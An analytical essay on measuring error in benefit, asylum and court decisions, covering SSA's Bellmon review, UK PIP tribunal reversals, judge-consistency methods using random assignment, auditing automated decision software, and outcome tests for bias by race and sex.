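SSA used about 1,000 of the cases to measure the effect of new evidence. Staff transcribed the hearings and cut out the claimant's testimony and any description of the claimant's appearance. Forty-eight other judges, chosen to have a similar mix of approval rates, decided these edited cases. Staff then removed everything added after the state agency's last decision, and another 48 judges decided what was left. The Office of Assessment decided the same stripped files under the state agencies' rules.

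| Record | Who decided | Claims approved |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including testimony | The original judges | 63% |
| No testimony from the claimant | Other judges | 46% |
| No testimony or later evidence | Other judges | 31% |
| No testimony or later evidence | Office of Assessment | 12% |

The original approval rate of 63% can be divided into four parts:

- 17 points depended on the claimant's testimony and appearance.
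- 15 points depended on evidence that arrived after the state agency's last decision.
- 19 points reflect differences between the judges and the Office in rules and in how they applied them.
- The last 12 points are claims that the Office would have approved on the state agency's own file and under its own rules.

Only the last part meets the conditions about evidence, rules and date. The state agencies had wrongly refused about 12% of these claims if their own rules were right, and about 31% if the judges' rules were right. Treating the 63% reversal rate as an error rate would overstate the errors by a factor of about five in the first case and two in the second.

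The four parts are approximate and would have been different if SSA had removed things in a different order, because the later evidence raised approval rates by 15 points among judges but only 3 at the Office. The 17 points for testimony are the least certain, because the original judges knew that someone's benefits depended on their decision, while the later judges knew that nothing depended on theirs. SSA acknowledged that this could have made the later group more or less generous. The estimate for later evidence is more reliable because, in the fifth of cases where nobody had added evidence, the two later groups of judges worked from the same record and their approval rates (40% and 36%) did not differ significantly.

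The experiment couldn't show whose rules were right. SSA treated the Council's decisions as the "correct" application of the judges' rules and concluded that the judges who approved the most claims were also wrong most often. It planned a single set of standards based on those of the state agencies and began checking judges' approvals but not their denials. According to the court's opinion in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), SSA initially planned to check every approval by judges who approved at least 70% of their cases. An advocate for claimants could have used the same table, treated the judges' rules as correct, and concluded that the state agencies needed checking.

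SSA was not a neutral reviewer either, because in the late 1970s it had pressed the state agencies to tighten their decisions. The share of claims they approved at reconsideration fell from 33% in 1975 to 15% in 1980. SSA itself suggested that judges might have kept approving the same kinds of claims while the agencies sent them more claims that the agencies would once have approved. It couldn't prove this, but the timing fits, and there had been no obvious change in the applicants or the written standards. If this explanation is right, the rise in reversals shows that the agencies had become stricter in their first decisions.

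### Why approval rates jump at the hearing

The pattern of approvals today is similar. The 1980 figures cover Disability Insurance decisions made that year, while the recent ones cover adults who applied for SSI in 2020.

| Stage | 1980 | 2020 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | 33% | 29.8% |
| Reconsideration | 15% | 13.3% |
| Hearing (recent figure includes higher appeals) | About 62% | 45.9% |

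Approval rates at reconsideration are close to the 13% that the Office of Assessment reached using the same rules. The rate rises sharply at the hearing, where several things change at once.

The most common change is new medical evidence, which claimants or judges had added in 74% of the Bellmon cases. Nearly all of it concerned a condition the claimant had already reported, and only 1% of those cases had new evidence solely about a new condition. SSA couldn't separate records showing that the old condition had worsened from records that merely documented it better. An auditor needs that distinction because better documentation might count against the first decision, while worsening health doesn't.

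Claimants also get older while they wait. SSA's rules take age into account when deciding whether someone could move to a different kind of work, and they become more lenient at 50 and again at 55. A person who can do only sedentary work and has no transferable skills may be denied at 49 and approved at 50 with the same health.

Finally, the hearing is usually the first time the claimant meets the person deciding the claim. A judge can see how someone sits, walks or answers questions, and may also feel sympathy. Most claimants also bring a representative. In fiscal year 1981, judges approved 61% of claims from represented claimants and 48% of those from claimants without a representative, although representatives may also have chosen the stronger cases.

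People who meet the decision maker don't always do better. Benefits and Work's *PIP face to face assessments seriously reduce success rates* reports that 44% of people assessed for PIP in person in 2024 received an award, compared with 57% of those assessed by telephone or video. The two groups may have had different health conditions, so the format may not have caused the difference.

### What British tribunals record

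The Ministry of Justice reports that tribunals changed the decision in the claimant's favour in 67% of the PIP appeals they cleared at a hearing between April and June 2026. This excludes appeals that DWP conceded earlier. The rate was 46% for Employment and Support Allowance and 45% for Universal Credit, whose appeals go to the same tribunal.

PIP reversals are in some ways easier to interpret than American ones. The tribunal decides afresh, so deference doesn't hold the rate down, and the fixed date means that worsening health since the decision shouldn't push it up. DWP also records a reason for each reversal, taken from the tribunal's decision notice. It gave these figures to the UK Parliament in February 2024:

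| Main reason for the reversal | 2014 | 2019 | 2020 | January to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New documents | 6% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Oral evidence | 75% | 43% | 26% | 37% |
| Different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 14% | 41% | 58% | 56% |
| Other | 4% | 12% | 11% | 6% |

The official view is that the system mostly works. Ministers point out that tribunals overturn only 3% of first decisions, and DWP has attributed its losses mainly to new evidence at the hearing, according to Disability Rights UK's *7 in 10 PIP appeals won on the same evidence DWP already held*. If so, the remedy is to collect evidence sooner. In April 2025, DWP told the UK Parliament that it recognised the reversal rate was high and that decision makers now had more time to contact claimants who might have more evidence.

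Claimants' organisations think the first decisions are bad. Disability Rights UK points out that a large share of reversals rest on the same facts and only a tiny share depend on new documents. The Justice Gap's *50,000 benefit decisions overturned without any new evidence* adds that DWP could have obtained the oral evidence itself. The food bank charity Trussell (2026) says decisions are "too often wrong" and cites the tribunals' reversal rate.

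The claimants' side is right that new evidence, if it means paperwork, explains almost none of the reversals. But "a different conclusion on substantially the same facts" describes a disagreement, and the Bellmon review found many disagreements between people applying the same rules. The best argument that these reversals reflect more than differences of judgement is how common they are. With a reversal rate of 67%, they would make up a little over a third of PIP hearings, while the Appeals Council approved 21% of the claims that judges had denied. Some of that 21% must have been real errors by the judges, so differences of judgement alone would probably produce a lower rate. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two benefits have different rules and PIP claimants choose whether to appeal.

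The oral evidence is harder to classify because DWP's table puts three different situations under the same heading. Most claimants have already described their difficulties to an assessor. When a claimant tells the tribunal about falling in the shower, the assessor may have heard this and left it out, in which case the tribunal has corrected an error. If the assessor never asked, DWP failed to investigate. If the assessor asked and the claimant said there was no problem, the tribunal heard something new.

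The table has other weaknesses. It allows only one reason per case, even if there were several, and the categories seem to depend on how tribunals work. The share of reversals attributed to oral evidence fell from 43% to 26% in a single year. This is more likely because tribunals decided more appeals on paper during the pandemic than because claimants had that much less to tell them in 2020.

Better data could decide between the two readings. In July 2025, DWP confirmed to the UK Parliament its commitment to audio-record assessments. Auditors could compare the recordings with claimants' testimony to see what the testimony added. DWP also has its own evidence about the quality of assessments. Westminster Brief's *Personal Independence Payment Assessments* (2025) reports that the government told Parliament independent auditors already check them. Disability News Service's *Information Commission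 orders DWP to release secret report* (2026) reports that the commission ordered the department in October 2026 to release a report on telephone assessments.

The most direct test would repeat the Bellmon experiment. Panels that don't know the outcome would decide the original files of some reversed and some upheld PIP claims, first without the tribunal testimony and then with it. The panels should approve most of the reversed claims from the file alone if the claimants are right, but only after seeing the testimony if the official reading is right.

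A change of policy may provide a weaker test. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026) announces that a review of PIP recommends a simpler claim form and clearer guidance on what evidence to provide. If missing evidence is the main problem, these changes should reduce reversals based on oral evidence and have little effect on those based on the same facts as the first decision.

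### Sorting the reversals

An auditor with access to the files can sort reversals into four groups by cause: new evidence, a different standard, an error on the same record, and the reviewer's discretion.

1. **Compare the evidence.** Find what the reviewer relied on and check whether the first decision maker had it. If not, the reversal belongs under *new evidence*. Note separately whether the evidence describes a later change in the claimant's circumstances, and whether the first decision maker should have obtained it.
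2. **Compare the rules.** If the evidence was the same, check which instructions each of them had to follow. If the claim passes under the reviewer's rules and fails under the first decision maker's, it belongs under *different standard*.
3. **Have other people decide the remaining cases.** Give the original file and the original rules to at least three qualified people who don't know either result. Mix in some denials that the reviewer upheld, so that they can't assume that every case was a reversal.
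4. **Separate errors from discretion.** If all or nearly all of them would have approved the claim, count the reversal as an *error on the same record*. If they are split, put it under *reviewer's discretion*. The size of the change is a useful check here. A move from no PIP award to the highest rate of both its components, which DWP has counted for the UK Parliament, is harder to put down to discretion than a move from one rate to the next.
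5. **Keep the doubtful cases visible.** Some files won't show what the reviewer relied on. Report them as unclassified, and calculate the error share twice, once with all of them counted as errors and once with none.

DWP's table is only enough to start classifying the PIP reversals in the first nine months of 2023. The 300 based on new documents probably belong under new evidence. Classifying the 11,800 based on oral evidence requires the assessment recordings or notes, and classifying the 17,500 based on substantially the same facts requires people to decide those cases again.

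## Using random assignment to separate strictness from inconsistency

Having several people decide the same file is the most direct way to measure how much they disagree, but it takes a lot of staff time. Many courts and agencies already assign cases at random, which allows a comparison that takes less time. As in Hausman's study of immigration judges, the judges all get cases from the same pool, so any lasting difference in approval rates comes from the judges.

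Differences in approval rates between decision-makers are much harder to interpret without random assignment. Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board sends claims to members with expertise in a particular country or type of claim. According to Norris, a member at the 10th percentile approved 15.8% of claims between 2006 and 2010, and a member at the 90th approved 82.1%. Norris doubts that specialisation could explain such a large gap, but some members may have received stronger claims.

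### How far apart judges are

The best-known figures come from *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), which analysed about 140,000 US asylum decisions by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and 88% before another in the same building.

Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, point out that the Miami comparison covers 23 judges who each heard at least 50 Colombian cases, and that the gap between the highest and lowest grant rates shrinks from 83 to 71 points when the judges with those two rates are excluded. Luck can't explain either gap. If all 23 judges had a 50% chance of granting asylum in each case, and each heard exactly 50 cases, the highest and lowest rates would typically differ by about 27 points.

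Disability judges also differ widely in how often they approve claims. Because judges in different hearing offices see different claimants, the Government Accountability Office's *Social Security Disability* (2017) used a statistical model to compare their decisions on adult claims from fiscal years 2007 to 2015. The model adjusted for the claimant's age and main impairment, whether the claimant had a representative, whether medical or vocational experts took part, the hearing office, the use of video, and unemployment and poverty in the claimant's state. After these adjustments, the chance of approval for a typical claim still differed by as much as 46 percentage points between a judge at the 5th percentile and one at the 95th.

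That spread narrowed by 5 points over the period. SSA credited its quality checks and training, but GAO found that the agency had never systematically evaluated those checks. The 46 points may be slightly too low, because the model controlled for some traits of the judges, such as their year of appointment. If judges appointed in certain years were stricter, the adjustment would remove part of a real difference between judges.

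Auerbach and Sobel think studies of asylum judges have exaggerated the problem. Even when a court assigns cases at random, two of its judges may not draw from the same pool of cases. One may hear more children's cases, or may have retired before the other arrived. Some people in deportation proceedings decide whether to apply for asylum only after learning who their judge is. In 28.7% of the cases Auerbach and Sobel studied, the judge at the last hearing was not the judge at the first, so attributing the outcome to the last judge can undo the random assignment.

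Their own analysis covers people who applied for asylum between 2007 and 2014, before the court assigned a judge. They compare the first judge in each case with another judge scheduled in the same court that day, and find only limited differences.

Part of the contrast with *Refugee Roulette* may come from how Auerbach and Sobel count cases. Judges granted 29.6% of the applications and denied 10.3%. The other 60% ended some other way, often because the applicant withdrew, and Auerbach and Sobel treat all of these as "not granted". If two judges' grant rates differed by 50 points among the cases they granted or denied, and the rest ended the same way under both, their overall grant rates would differ by only 20 points. Including the other 60% makes sense, since an applicant may withdraw because of the judge. But *Refugee Roulette* left such cases out, so the two sets of figures measure different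 things.

### How often judges would disagree

A gap between two judges' approval rates measures a difference in strictness, not how often they would decide the same case differently. For example, two judges who each approve half of all claims might agree on every claim or on none.

Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, calculates the range of inconsistency that is possible given judges' approval rates. For example, one judge might approve 30 of 100 claims and another 60 of the same 100.

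1. They disagree least if the second judge approves all of the first judge's 30 claims. They then disagree only about the second judge's other 30 approvals, or 30% of claims.
2. They disagree most if they approve none of the same claims. They then disagree about 30 + 60 = 90 claims, and agree only on the 10 that both refuse.

In general, if the approval rates are *a* and *b*, the share of cases on which the judges disagree lies between

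|*a* − *b*| and the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*.

The last expression applies when the two rates add up to more than 100%, because some of the approvals must then overlap.

The US Supreme Court offers a check because its justices vote on the same cases, so their disagreements are directly observable. Between the 2000 and 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%, near the bottom of that range.

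An auditor can narrow the range of possible disagreement by splitting the claims into types. Suppose half of the 100 claims come from one country and half from another. The first judge approves 10% of claims from the first country and 50% from the second, while the second judge approves 90% and 30%. Their overall approval rates are still 30% and 60%, but they must disagree on at least 80% of claims from the first country and 20% from the second, so the minimum overall disagreement rises from 30% to 50%.

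Auerbach and Sobel lower the top of the range by assuming that evidence missing from the data doesn't make one judge more favourable to a claim and the other less favourable. The judges then agree at least as often as they would if their decisions were unrelated. With approval rates of 30% and 60%, they agree on at least 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46% of claims and disagree on at most 54%. The assumption seems reasonable for most evidence, but it would fail if, for instance, a polished written statement persuaded one judge and made the other suspicious.

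Fischman also shows how to calculate a minimum error rate from approval rates, even when nobody knows which judge is right. Suppose every claim has one correct answer and the two judges split the caseload equally. If 45% of claims are valid, the first judge, who approves 30%, must wrongly refuse at least 15% of the claims he or she decides. The second, who approves 60%, must wrongly approve at least 15%. The average error rate is therefore at least 15%, and no other share of valid claims would make that minimum lower. If instead neither judge ever makes a mistake, the law must leave at least 30% of claims open to either answer.

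### Checking one judge with another

Norris goes further by studying a court that reviews cases in two rounds. Claimants refused by Canada's refugee board can ask the Federal Court to review the refusal, and about 65% do. A first judge reads the papers and decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, the claimant gets a full hearing, usually before a different judge, who decides whether the board's refusal was reasonable. The court assigns judges in both rounds based on their schedules, without considering what is in the files.

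The method works like this:

1. Each claim has a strength, *r*, which is roughly how good it looks to the court's judges on average.
2. Each judge has a threshold, *g*, and a stricter judge has a higher one.
3. Judges don't see a claim's strength perfectly. A judge approves a claim when *r* > *g* + *e*, where *e* is an error that varies at random from case to case. The more widely a judge's errors vary, the more inconsistent the judge is.
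4. Take two first-round judges who approve the same share of claims. The more consistent one will have picked more of the strong claims, so judges in the second round will confirm more of that judge's approvals.
5. The first round also helps to measure the second-round judges. When claims come from a stricter first-round judge, they are stronger on average, and a consistent second-round judge's approval rate should rise more in response.
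6. To compare judges with different approval rates, Norris uses the timing of decisions. Judges may become stricter late in the week or just before lunch, which moves *g* without changing the claims.

(The threshold *g* ranks judges by strictness, but turning it into an error-cost ratio takes further work.)

A hypothetical example shows why step 4 works. Two judges each see 1,000 claims, 200 strong and 800 weak. The second-round judge approves 80% of the strong claims and 20% of the weak ones.

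| | Consistent judge | Inconsistent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the first round | 200 | 200 |
| Strong claims among them | 160 | 80 |
| Weak claims among them | 40 | 120 |
| Confirmed in the second round | 136 | 88 |
| Share confirmed | 68% | 44% |

The second-round judge in this example makes many mistakes, but the method still works as long as that judge approves strong claims more often than weak ones. If the second-round judge tossed a coin, both first-round judges would have 50% of their approvals confirmed.

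The pattern is milder in the Canadian data. Among judges who approved about 15% of claims in the first round, the share of those approvals confirmed in the second round ranged from 38% to 48%, after Norris adjusted for small samples and for how strict the second-round judges were.

This design also avoids the selection effect in most appeal records, because everyone who passes the first round can have a hearing. A benefits agency could make the same comparison using denials. If two officers deny the same share of claims, the more consistent one should have fewer denials reversed, provided that reviewers look at all the denials or a random sample rather than only the appealed ones.

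### What the Canadian court's decisions revealed

First-round judges approved only 14% of claims, and 44% of those succeeded at the hearing, so about 6% of all claims succeeded. By Norris's 2017 estimates, two equally strict first-round judges would disagree on 13.2% of claimants. Even if two judges each approved 14% of claims at random, they would disagree on only 24% (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), so the actual judges were about halfway between perfect consistency and pure chance. An equally strict colleague would have refused 58% of the claims that the average judge approved.

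*Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (Norris, 2018), a dissertation that includes a later version of the study, keeps the 13% estimate and gives more prominence to a comparison with strictness. An average pair of judges disagrees on 23% of cases, but would disagree on 8% if every judge were perfectly consistent and they differed only in strictness. Norris cites a 1974 study with a similar conclusion, in which Partridge and Eldridge gave 50 US district court judges identical hypothetical cases and found that consistently harsh or lenient judges caused only a minor part of the variation in sentences.

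Norris also estimates that if every claimant who reached the court had a full hearing, 19.4% of the board's denials would be overturned, compared with the actual 6%. The later version of the paper has the same figures. A simpler calculation gives the 19.4% estimate some support. One unusually lenient first-round judge approved 66.7% of claims, and 27.4% of those succeeded at the hearing, so 18.3% of all the judge's claims succeeded even though a third were never heard. Most of these successes are remands, in which a different board member decides the claim again, rather than grants of refugee status.

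Most of the gap between 6% and 19.4% comes from strictness, because first-round judges let so few claims through to a hearing. Norris presents the gap mainly as a failure to pick the right claims, but the same model implies that picking the strongest 14% perfectly would have raised overall success only to about 8.5%. Norris treats the 19.4% as a description of how well the first round works rather than a forecast, because judges would have about seven times as many hearings if every claim got one, and might decide them differently.

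Experienced judges were much more consistent. If every judge had less than a year on the court, an equally strict colleague would refuse 74% of a typical judge's approvals, compared with 30% if every judge had ten years' experience. Heavier workloads made newer judges less consistent but had no clear effect on experienced ones. The inconsistency therefore seems to reflect limited skill more than how judges weigh the two kinds of error.

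### Where the method can fail

The court may not assign cases at random. Norris found that lenient and strict judges received claims with about the same predicted chance of success, as random assignment would produce, but other courts may not pass this test. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) looked for near-random assignment in Philadelphia's eviction court by comparing judges only within narrow slots of the hearing calendar. Narrower slots made the cases more alike, but the usable slots covered just 28.6% of eligible cases. The assigned judge predicted decisions strongly enough to be useful in only 3 of 14 versions of the analysis.

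The method also requires judges in both rounds to apply the same criteria. Suppose one first-round judge cares most about unfair procedure, while the second-round judges care most about whether the board ignored evidence. Few of the first judge's approvals would succeed, and that judge would look inconsistent despite having steady priorities. Norris tested for this by checking whether particular pairs of judges agreed unusually often, as they would if they shared priorities. They didn't, which suggests that most of the inconsistency came from misreading individual cases. The evidence isn't conclusive, because judges who got the same case in both rounds tended to repeat their earlier view, which could reflect either stable priorities or the same misreading twice.

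A third assumption is that judges decide independently. If second-round judges deferred to a respected colleague, that colleague would look more consistent than they were. Norris's conversations with judges suggest that they rarely look up who decided the first round. First-round judges could also make the same mistakes, for instance if a well-written brief makes a weak claim look strong to all of them. In that case, equally strict judges might disagree on as few as 3.6% of claimants. Courts that sit in panels violate this assumption more clearly. *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions* estimates that on Switzerland's asylum appeals court, the chair's view rather than the majority's determined the outcome in 45% of cases.

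Using timing is harder to defend because it assumes that tired judges become stricter but not more careless. Norris found no significant effect of timing on the size of judges' errors, but the estimate for lunchtime hearings was too imprecise to rule one out. An analysis without the timing data gave similar results, though it relied more on assumptions about how claim strength and judges' errors are distributed.

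Even if all these assumptions hold, judges can be consistent without being accurate. Fischman imagines a court where two judges decide every case wrongly in the same way. They are perfectly consistent, and adding a third judge who is always right would make the court less consistent.

Many agencies have no second round to use as a check. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for researchers who study randomly assigned decision makers, describes an indirect test that uses people's later outcomes. If two examiners approve the same share of claims and would choose the same claimants, all the people assigned to each, approved or not, should do equally well on average. Suppose 30% of the people assigned to the first examiner are working three years later, compared with 20% of those assigned to the second. If the samples are large, the examiners probably chose different people. Equal outcomes would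 be weaker evidence of agreement, because approval might change everyone's chance of working by the same amount, in which case the averages would match even if the examiners chose different people.

### When software decides

If one program decides every claim, an auditor has no second judge to compare it with. The auditor has to find or create some other variation that is unrelated to the merit of the claims.

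**Staggered releases** are one source of random assignment. An insurer could give a new version of its software to a random half of its plans in March and to the rest in June. Until June, differences in approval rates between the two halves would come from the software. If the insurer also runs the old version in the background on the same files, the auditor can count how often the two versions disagree. Approval rates alone don't show this, because versions that approve 70% and 65% of claims could disagree on anywhere from 5% to 65% of them. The comparison between plans fails if the insurer releases the new version first where it expects the least trouble.

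**A changed threshold** does what Norris hoped tiredness would do, but more cleanly. Suppose a program approves claims that score at least 0.8, and the insurer lowers the threshold to 0.7. Claims that score between 0.7 and 0.8 now pass, though their scores haven't changed. Independent reviewers can then read random samples of these newly approved claims and of the claims that scored above and below them. If the scores rank claims well, the newly approved claims should be stronger than those still refused and weaker than those the program approved before. If all three groups look alike, the program is poor at telling strong claims from weak ones, whatever its threshold. The auditor should use claims submitted before anyone outside knew about the change, since doctors may write their requests differently once they know the new threshold.

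An insurer's contractors can be compared in the same way as judges if the insurer divides similar requests between them by something arbitrary, such as the last digit of the case number. The same reviewers should then decide a random sample of each contractor's denials. If both contractors deny 20% of requests and reviewers uphold more of one's denials, that contractor is probably more consistent, for the same reason as in Norris's comparison. But if one contractor handles requests for nursing homes and the other handles requests for scans, the two sets of requests aren't comparable.

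Running an automated system repeatedly on the same file measures its inconsistency without random assignment. Ordinary rule-based software gives the same answer every time, so its inconsistency on this test is zero even if every answer is wrong. A language model's answers may vary. If it approves a file 70% of the time, two separate runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The auditor should also change details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the documents, because a model can give identical answers to identical files and still change its answer over trivial differences.

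Comparing several AI models on the same files can help too, but two may not be enough. *mimeo* (2026) had AI models judge pairs of answers and notes that when two judges disagree, it takes a larger panel to show whether one of them is an outlier or the measure itself is unstable. Agreement can also mislead. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked AI judges to predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something. Judges built on different models, or given different instructions, agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real results.

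## Estimating how much weight the system gives each kind of error

Norris's method can rank judges by strictness, but the ranking doesn't show how much worse a judge considers a wrongful approval than a wrongful denial. Economists estimate such weights by *revealed preference*. They compare the options a decision-maker chose with those it rejected, and work out which values would make those choices best.

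### Freeway routes in California

Economists first used this approach to study consumers. Daniel McFadden adapted it to a government agency in two papers with the same title, *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*. The first (1975) develops the theory, and the second (1976) presents evidence from the California Division of Highways, which chose among possible routes for each new freeway.

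A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the method works. Each route gets a score, which adds up its features after multiplying each by an unknown weight:

score = *b*₁ × (benefits in $ millions) − *b*₂ × (hundreds of homes demolished).

The agency usually picks the route with the highest score, but not always, because the researcher can't observe everything that matters to it. In the *multinomial logit* model, the probability that it picks route *i* is

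exp(score of *i*) / (sum of exp(score) over all the routes).

The researcher then looks for the weights that make the agency's actual choices most probable. Suppose these weights add 0.1 points to a route's score for every $1 million in benefits and subtract 0.3 points for every 100 homes demolished. If two routes differ only in that one brings $10 million more in benefits, its score is 1 point higher and the agency picks it 73% of the time. If that route also demolishes 200 more homes, its lead shrinks to 0.4 points and the agency picks it 60% of the time. Dividing 0.3 by 0.1 shows that the agency behaves as if demolishing 100 homes cost $3 million. If its choices were twice as noisy, the weights would fall to 0.05 and 0.15, but the implied cost would still be $3 million.

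McFadden wanted a criterion such that the agency "behaves as if it were following this decision rule", whether or not anyone there had written it down. He tested how the agency compared benefits and costs, what value it implicitly gave to indirect effects, and whether political factors influenced its choices. *Relating cost-benefit analysis results with transport project decisions in the Netherlands* (Annema, Frenken and colleagues, 2017) reports that economic criteria mainly explained the agency's decisions from 1958 to 1966, and that the ratio of benefits to costs mattered most.

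Later studies of transport decisions have rarely found such a clear objective. In Norway, a 1996 study found that the benefit-cost ratio helped explain road priorities in only 4 of 15 regions. The road authorities said the ratio left out several important effects. Annema and colleagues examined 454 versions of Dutch transport projects from 2000 to 2012 and found no significant link between a version's net benefit and whether politicians chose it. However, versions with a positive net benefit were less likely to be rejected outright.

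The Dutch politicians rejected all 50 road-pricing proposals, even though 85% of them were expected to bring a net benefit. Annema and colleagues left these proposals out of their statistical model because they distorted the results. A positive weight on net benefits can't explain the rejections, so something else must have decided them, perhaps voters' dislike of tolls. Similarly, if an auditor of claims decisions leaves out a factor the office cares about, the auditor may find no objective at all or attribute the missing factor's weight to another factor that tends to occur with it.

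Revealed preference is especially useful when the inferred weights can be compared with official ones. Eliasson and Lundberg (2010), in *Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?*, inferred the values behind Swedish planners' investment choices. The planners gave more weight to freight and less to traffic safety than the official guidelines recommended, so their effective objective differed from the stated one. A later Swedish study found that politicians' choices were close to random when judged by costs and benefits alone.

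The method can also estimate how much weight decision-makers give to politics. In *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) studied California's high-speed rail project, which voters approved in 2008. They showed that support was higher in places that stood to gain more from the line. They then compared the planned network with alternative designs and concluded that the planners had put a lot of weight on winning votes.

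### Claims close to the bar

When an office can only approve or deny a claim, the weight to estimate is the error-cost ratio. A claim exactly at the office's approval threshold has probability *t* of being valid. We can therefore estimate *t* from the share of valid claims among those the office only just denies, then calculate the ratio from *t*.

Random assignment can help an auditor find these claims. Suppose that out of every 1,000 claims, one judge approves 500, of which 450 are valid, and a slightly more lenient judge approves 550, of which 485 are valid. The extra 50 approvals include 35 valid claims, or 70%. This puts the threshold near 0.7 and the ratio near 2.3 to one. The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would approve every claim the stricter judge would. Someone must also determine which claims were valid.

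Auditors who only want to know whether a system treats two groups differently can use the *outcome test*, which the economist Gary Becker proposed. If an office applies the same standard to both groups, the claims it narrowly denies should be equally likely to be valid in each group, and an accurate reviewer should reverse those denials at the same rate. If the reviewer reverses a larger share of one group's narrow denials, the office has probably set a higher standard for that group.

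The trouble is that published reversal rates are averages over all appealed denials, including hopeless ones. In this invented example, the office refuses 200 claims from each of four groups, everyone appeals, and the reviewer is always right:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless denials (10% valid) | 100 | 180 | 160 | 120 |
| Denials close to the bar | 100 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
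| Valid share of those close to the bar | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Reversals | 80 | 32 | 44 | 44 |
| Overall reversal rate | 40% | 16% | 22% | 22% |

The office uses the same bar for groups A and B, but group A's reversal rate is two and a half times as high because more of its claims fall close to the bar. Groups C and D have the same reversal rate even though the office holds group C to a much higher bar. Economists call this mismatch between average rates and bars the *infra-marginality problem*. In real records, differences in who appeals distort the averages further.

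### Death sentences on appeal

That second distortion is smaller for death sentences, because most US states with the death penalty review every death sentence on *direct appeal*, whether or not the prisoner asks. Alesina and La Ferrara (2014), in *A Test of Racial Bias in Capital Sentencing*, used this to apply an outcome test to trial courts. They assume that a court minimises a weighted sum of two errors, sentencing an innocent person and letting a guilty one go free. They define racial bias as weights that depend on the race of the defendant or the victim. If a court is unbiased, their model predicts that higher courts will find errors equally often for every combination of defendant and victim race.

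The data cover capital appeals that became final between 1973 and 1995. On direct appeal, higher courts found errors 3 percentage points more often when a minority defendant had killed a white victim than when the victim was also from a minority. In habeas corpus challenges, which come later, the difference was 9 points. The pattern came from Southern states.

The 3-point difference is better evidence than the 9-point difference. Habeas corpus cases involve only prisoners whose sentences survived the first review and who kept challenging them, so selection could account for part of the 9 points. Infra-marginality could affect both figures. If prosecutors sought the death penalty on weaker evidence when the victim was white, more of those cases would fall close to the threshold, and the error rate would be higher even if the courts treated everyone alike. Reversals in capital cases also usually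 correct legal mistakes, such as faulty jury instructions or an incompetent defence, and don't establish that the defendant was innocent.

### Do wrongful denials of women count for less?

Low and Pistaferri use SSA's first decisions and no appeal records. They compare those decisions with what applicants said about their own health in the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews Americans over 50 and their spouses every two years. About 80% of participants let researchers link their answers to SSA's files. The comparison covers 1,605 applications from people who had an interview within a year of applying.

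Low and Pistaferri count an applicant as disabled if the person reported a health problem that wasn't temporary and kept them from working altogether, which is close to SSA's definition. Only about half of the applicants met Low and Pistaferri's criteria, so they don't seem to have exaggerated in the survey to justify their applications.

SSA refused 60% of the disabled women and 42% of the disabled men. Part of this gap reflects differences in age, work history and illness. Among men and women who were similar in these and many other respects, the gap was 12.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 21 points. In an earlier version of the study, Low and Pistaferri put it at 20 points. Other definitions of disability and other samples gave gaps of 7 to 15 points.

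The gap arises when evaluators judge whether an applicant can work. They accepted women's medical conditions about as readily as men's, but they were 14 percentage points more likely to refuse a disabled woman than a disabled man on the ground that the applicant could still do their old job or some other work.

Women were also about 7 points less likely than men to receive a wrongful approval, though this estimate is less stable. Holding women to a higher standard would produce this combination of more wrongful denials and fewer wrongful approvals. If women's files were simply harder to judge, we would expect evaluators to make more mistakes of both kinds about women.

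To estimate the size of that difference, Low and Pistaferri assume that SSA sees a noisy signal of each applicant's limitations and tries to minimise the total cost of its errors. It then refuses anyone whose probability of being disabled is below the threshold CA / (CA + CD), but the two costs can now depend on whether the applicant is a man or a woman. Three things could cause the gap:

- **Official rules.** SSA is supposed to take age, education and work experience into account, and men and women differ in these.
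- **Statistical discrimination.** Evaluators might use gender as a clue, giving a woman a lower probability of being disabled than a man with the same file because of real differences between the groups.
- **A different bar.** Evaluators might require a higher probability before approving a woman. Economists call this "taste-based discrimination", but it doesn't imply hostility. It means that wrongly refusing a woman counts for less, relative to wrongly approving one, than it does for a man.

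To separate these, the researchers need to know whether women who report a disability are as ill as men who do. They use a survey in which participants read the same descriptions of imaginary people, randomly named "Mark" or "Tamara", and rated how limited each person was. Participants were slightly less likely to rate Tamara as disabled, which the researchers treat in their model as evidence that women really are slightly less limited. But the participants may have been biased, in which case the model probably overestimates women's health and underestimates the difference between the bars.

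Low and Pistaferri estimate that SSA behaves as if a wrongful denial, relative to a wrongful approval, had about 53% as much weight for women as for men. If SSA required a 0.5 probability of disability to approve a man, it would require about 0.65 to approve a woman. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 30% to 92% based on its standard error.

They also use the model to predict the wrongful denial rate under other conditions:

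| What differs between men and women | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, as estimated | 62% | 50% |
| Only the characteristics in SSA's rules | 35% | 46% |
| All characteristics, plus statistical discrimination | 36% | 50% |
| All characteristics, plus a different bar | 60% | 50% |

In the model, the separate bar explains nearly all the extra wrongful denials of women. Without it, disabled women would be denied less often than disabled men.

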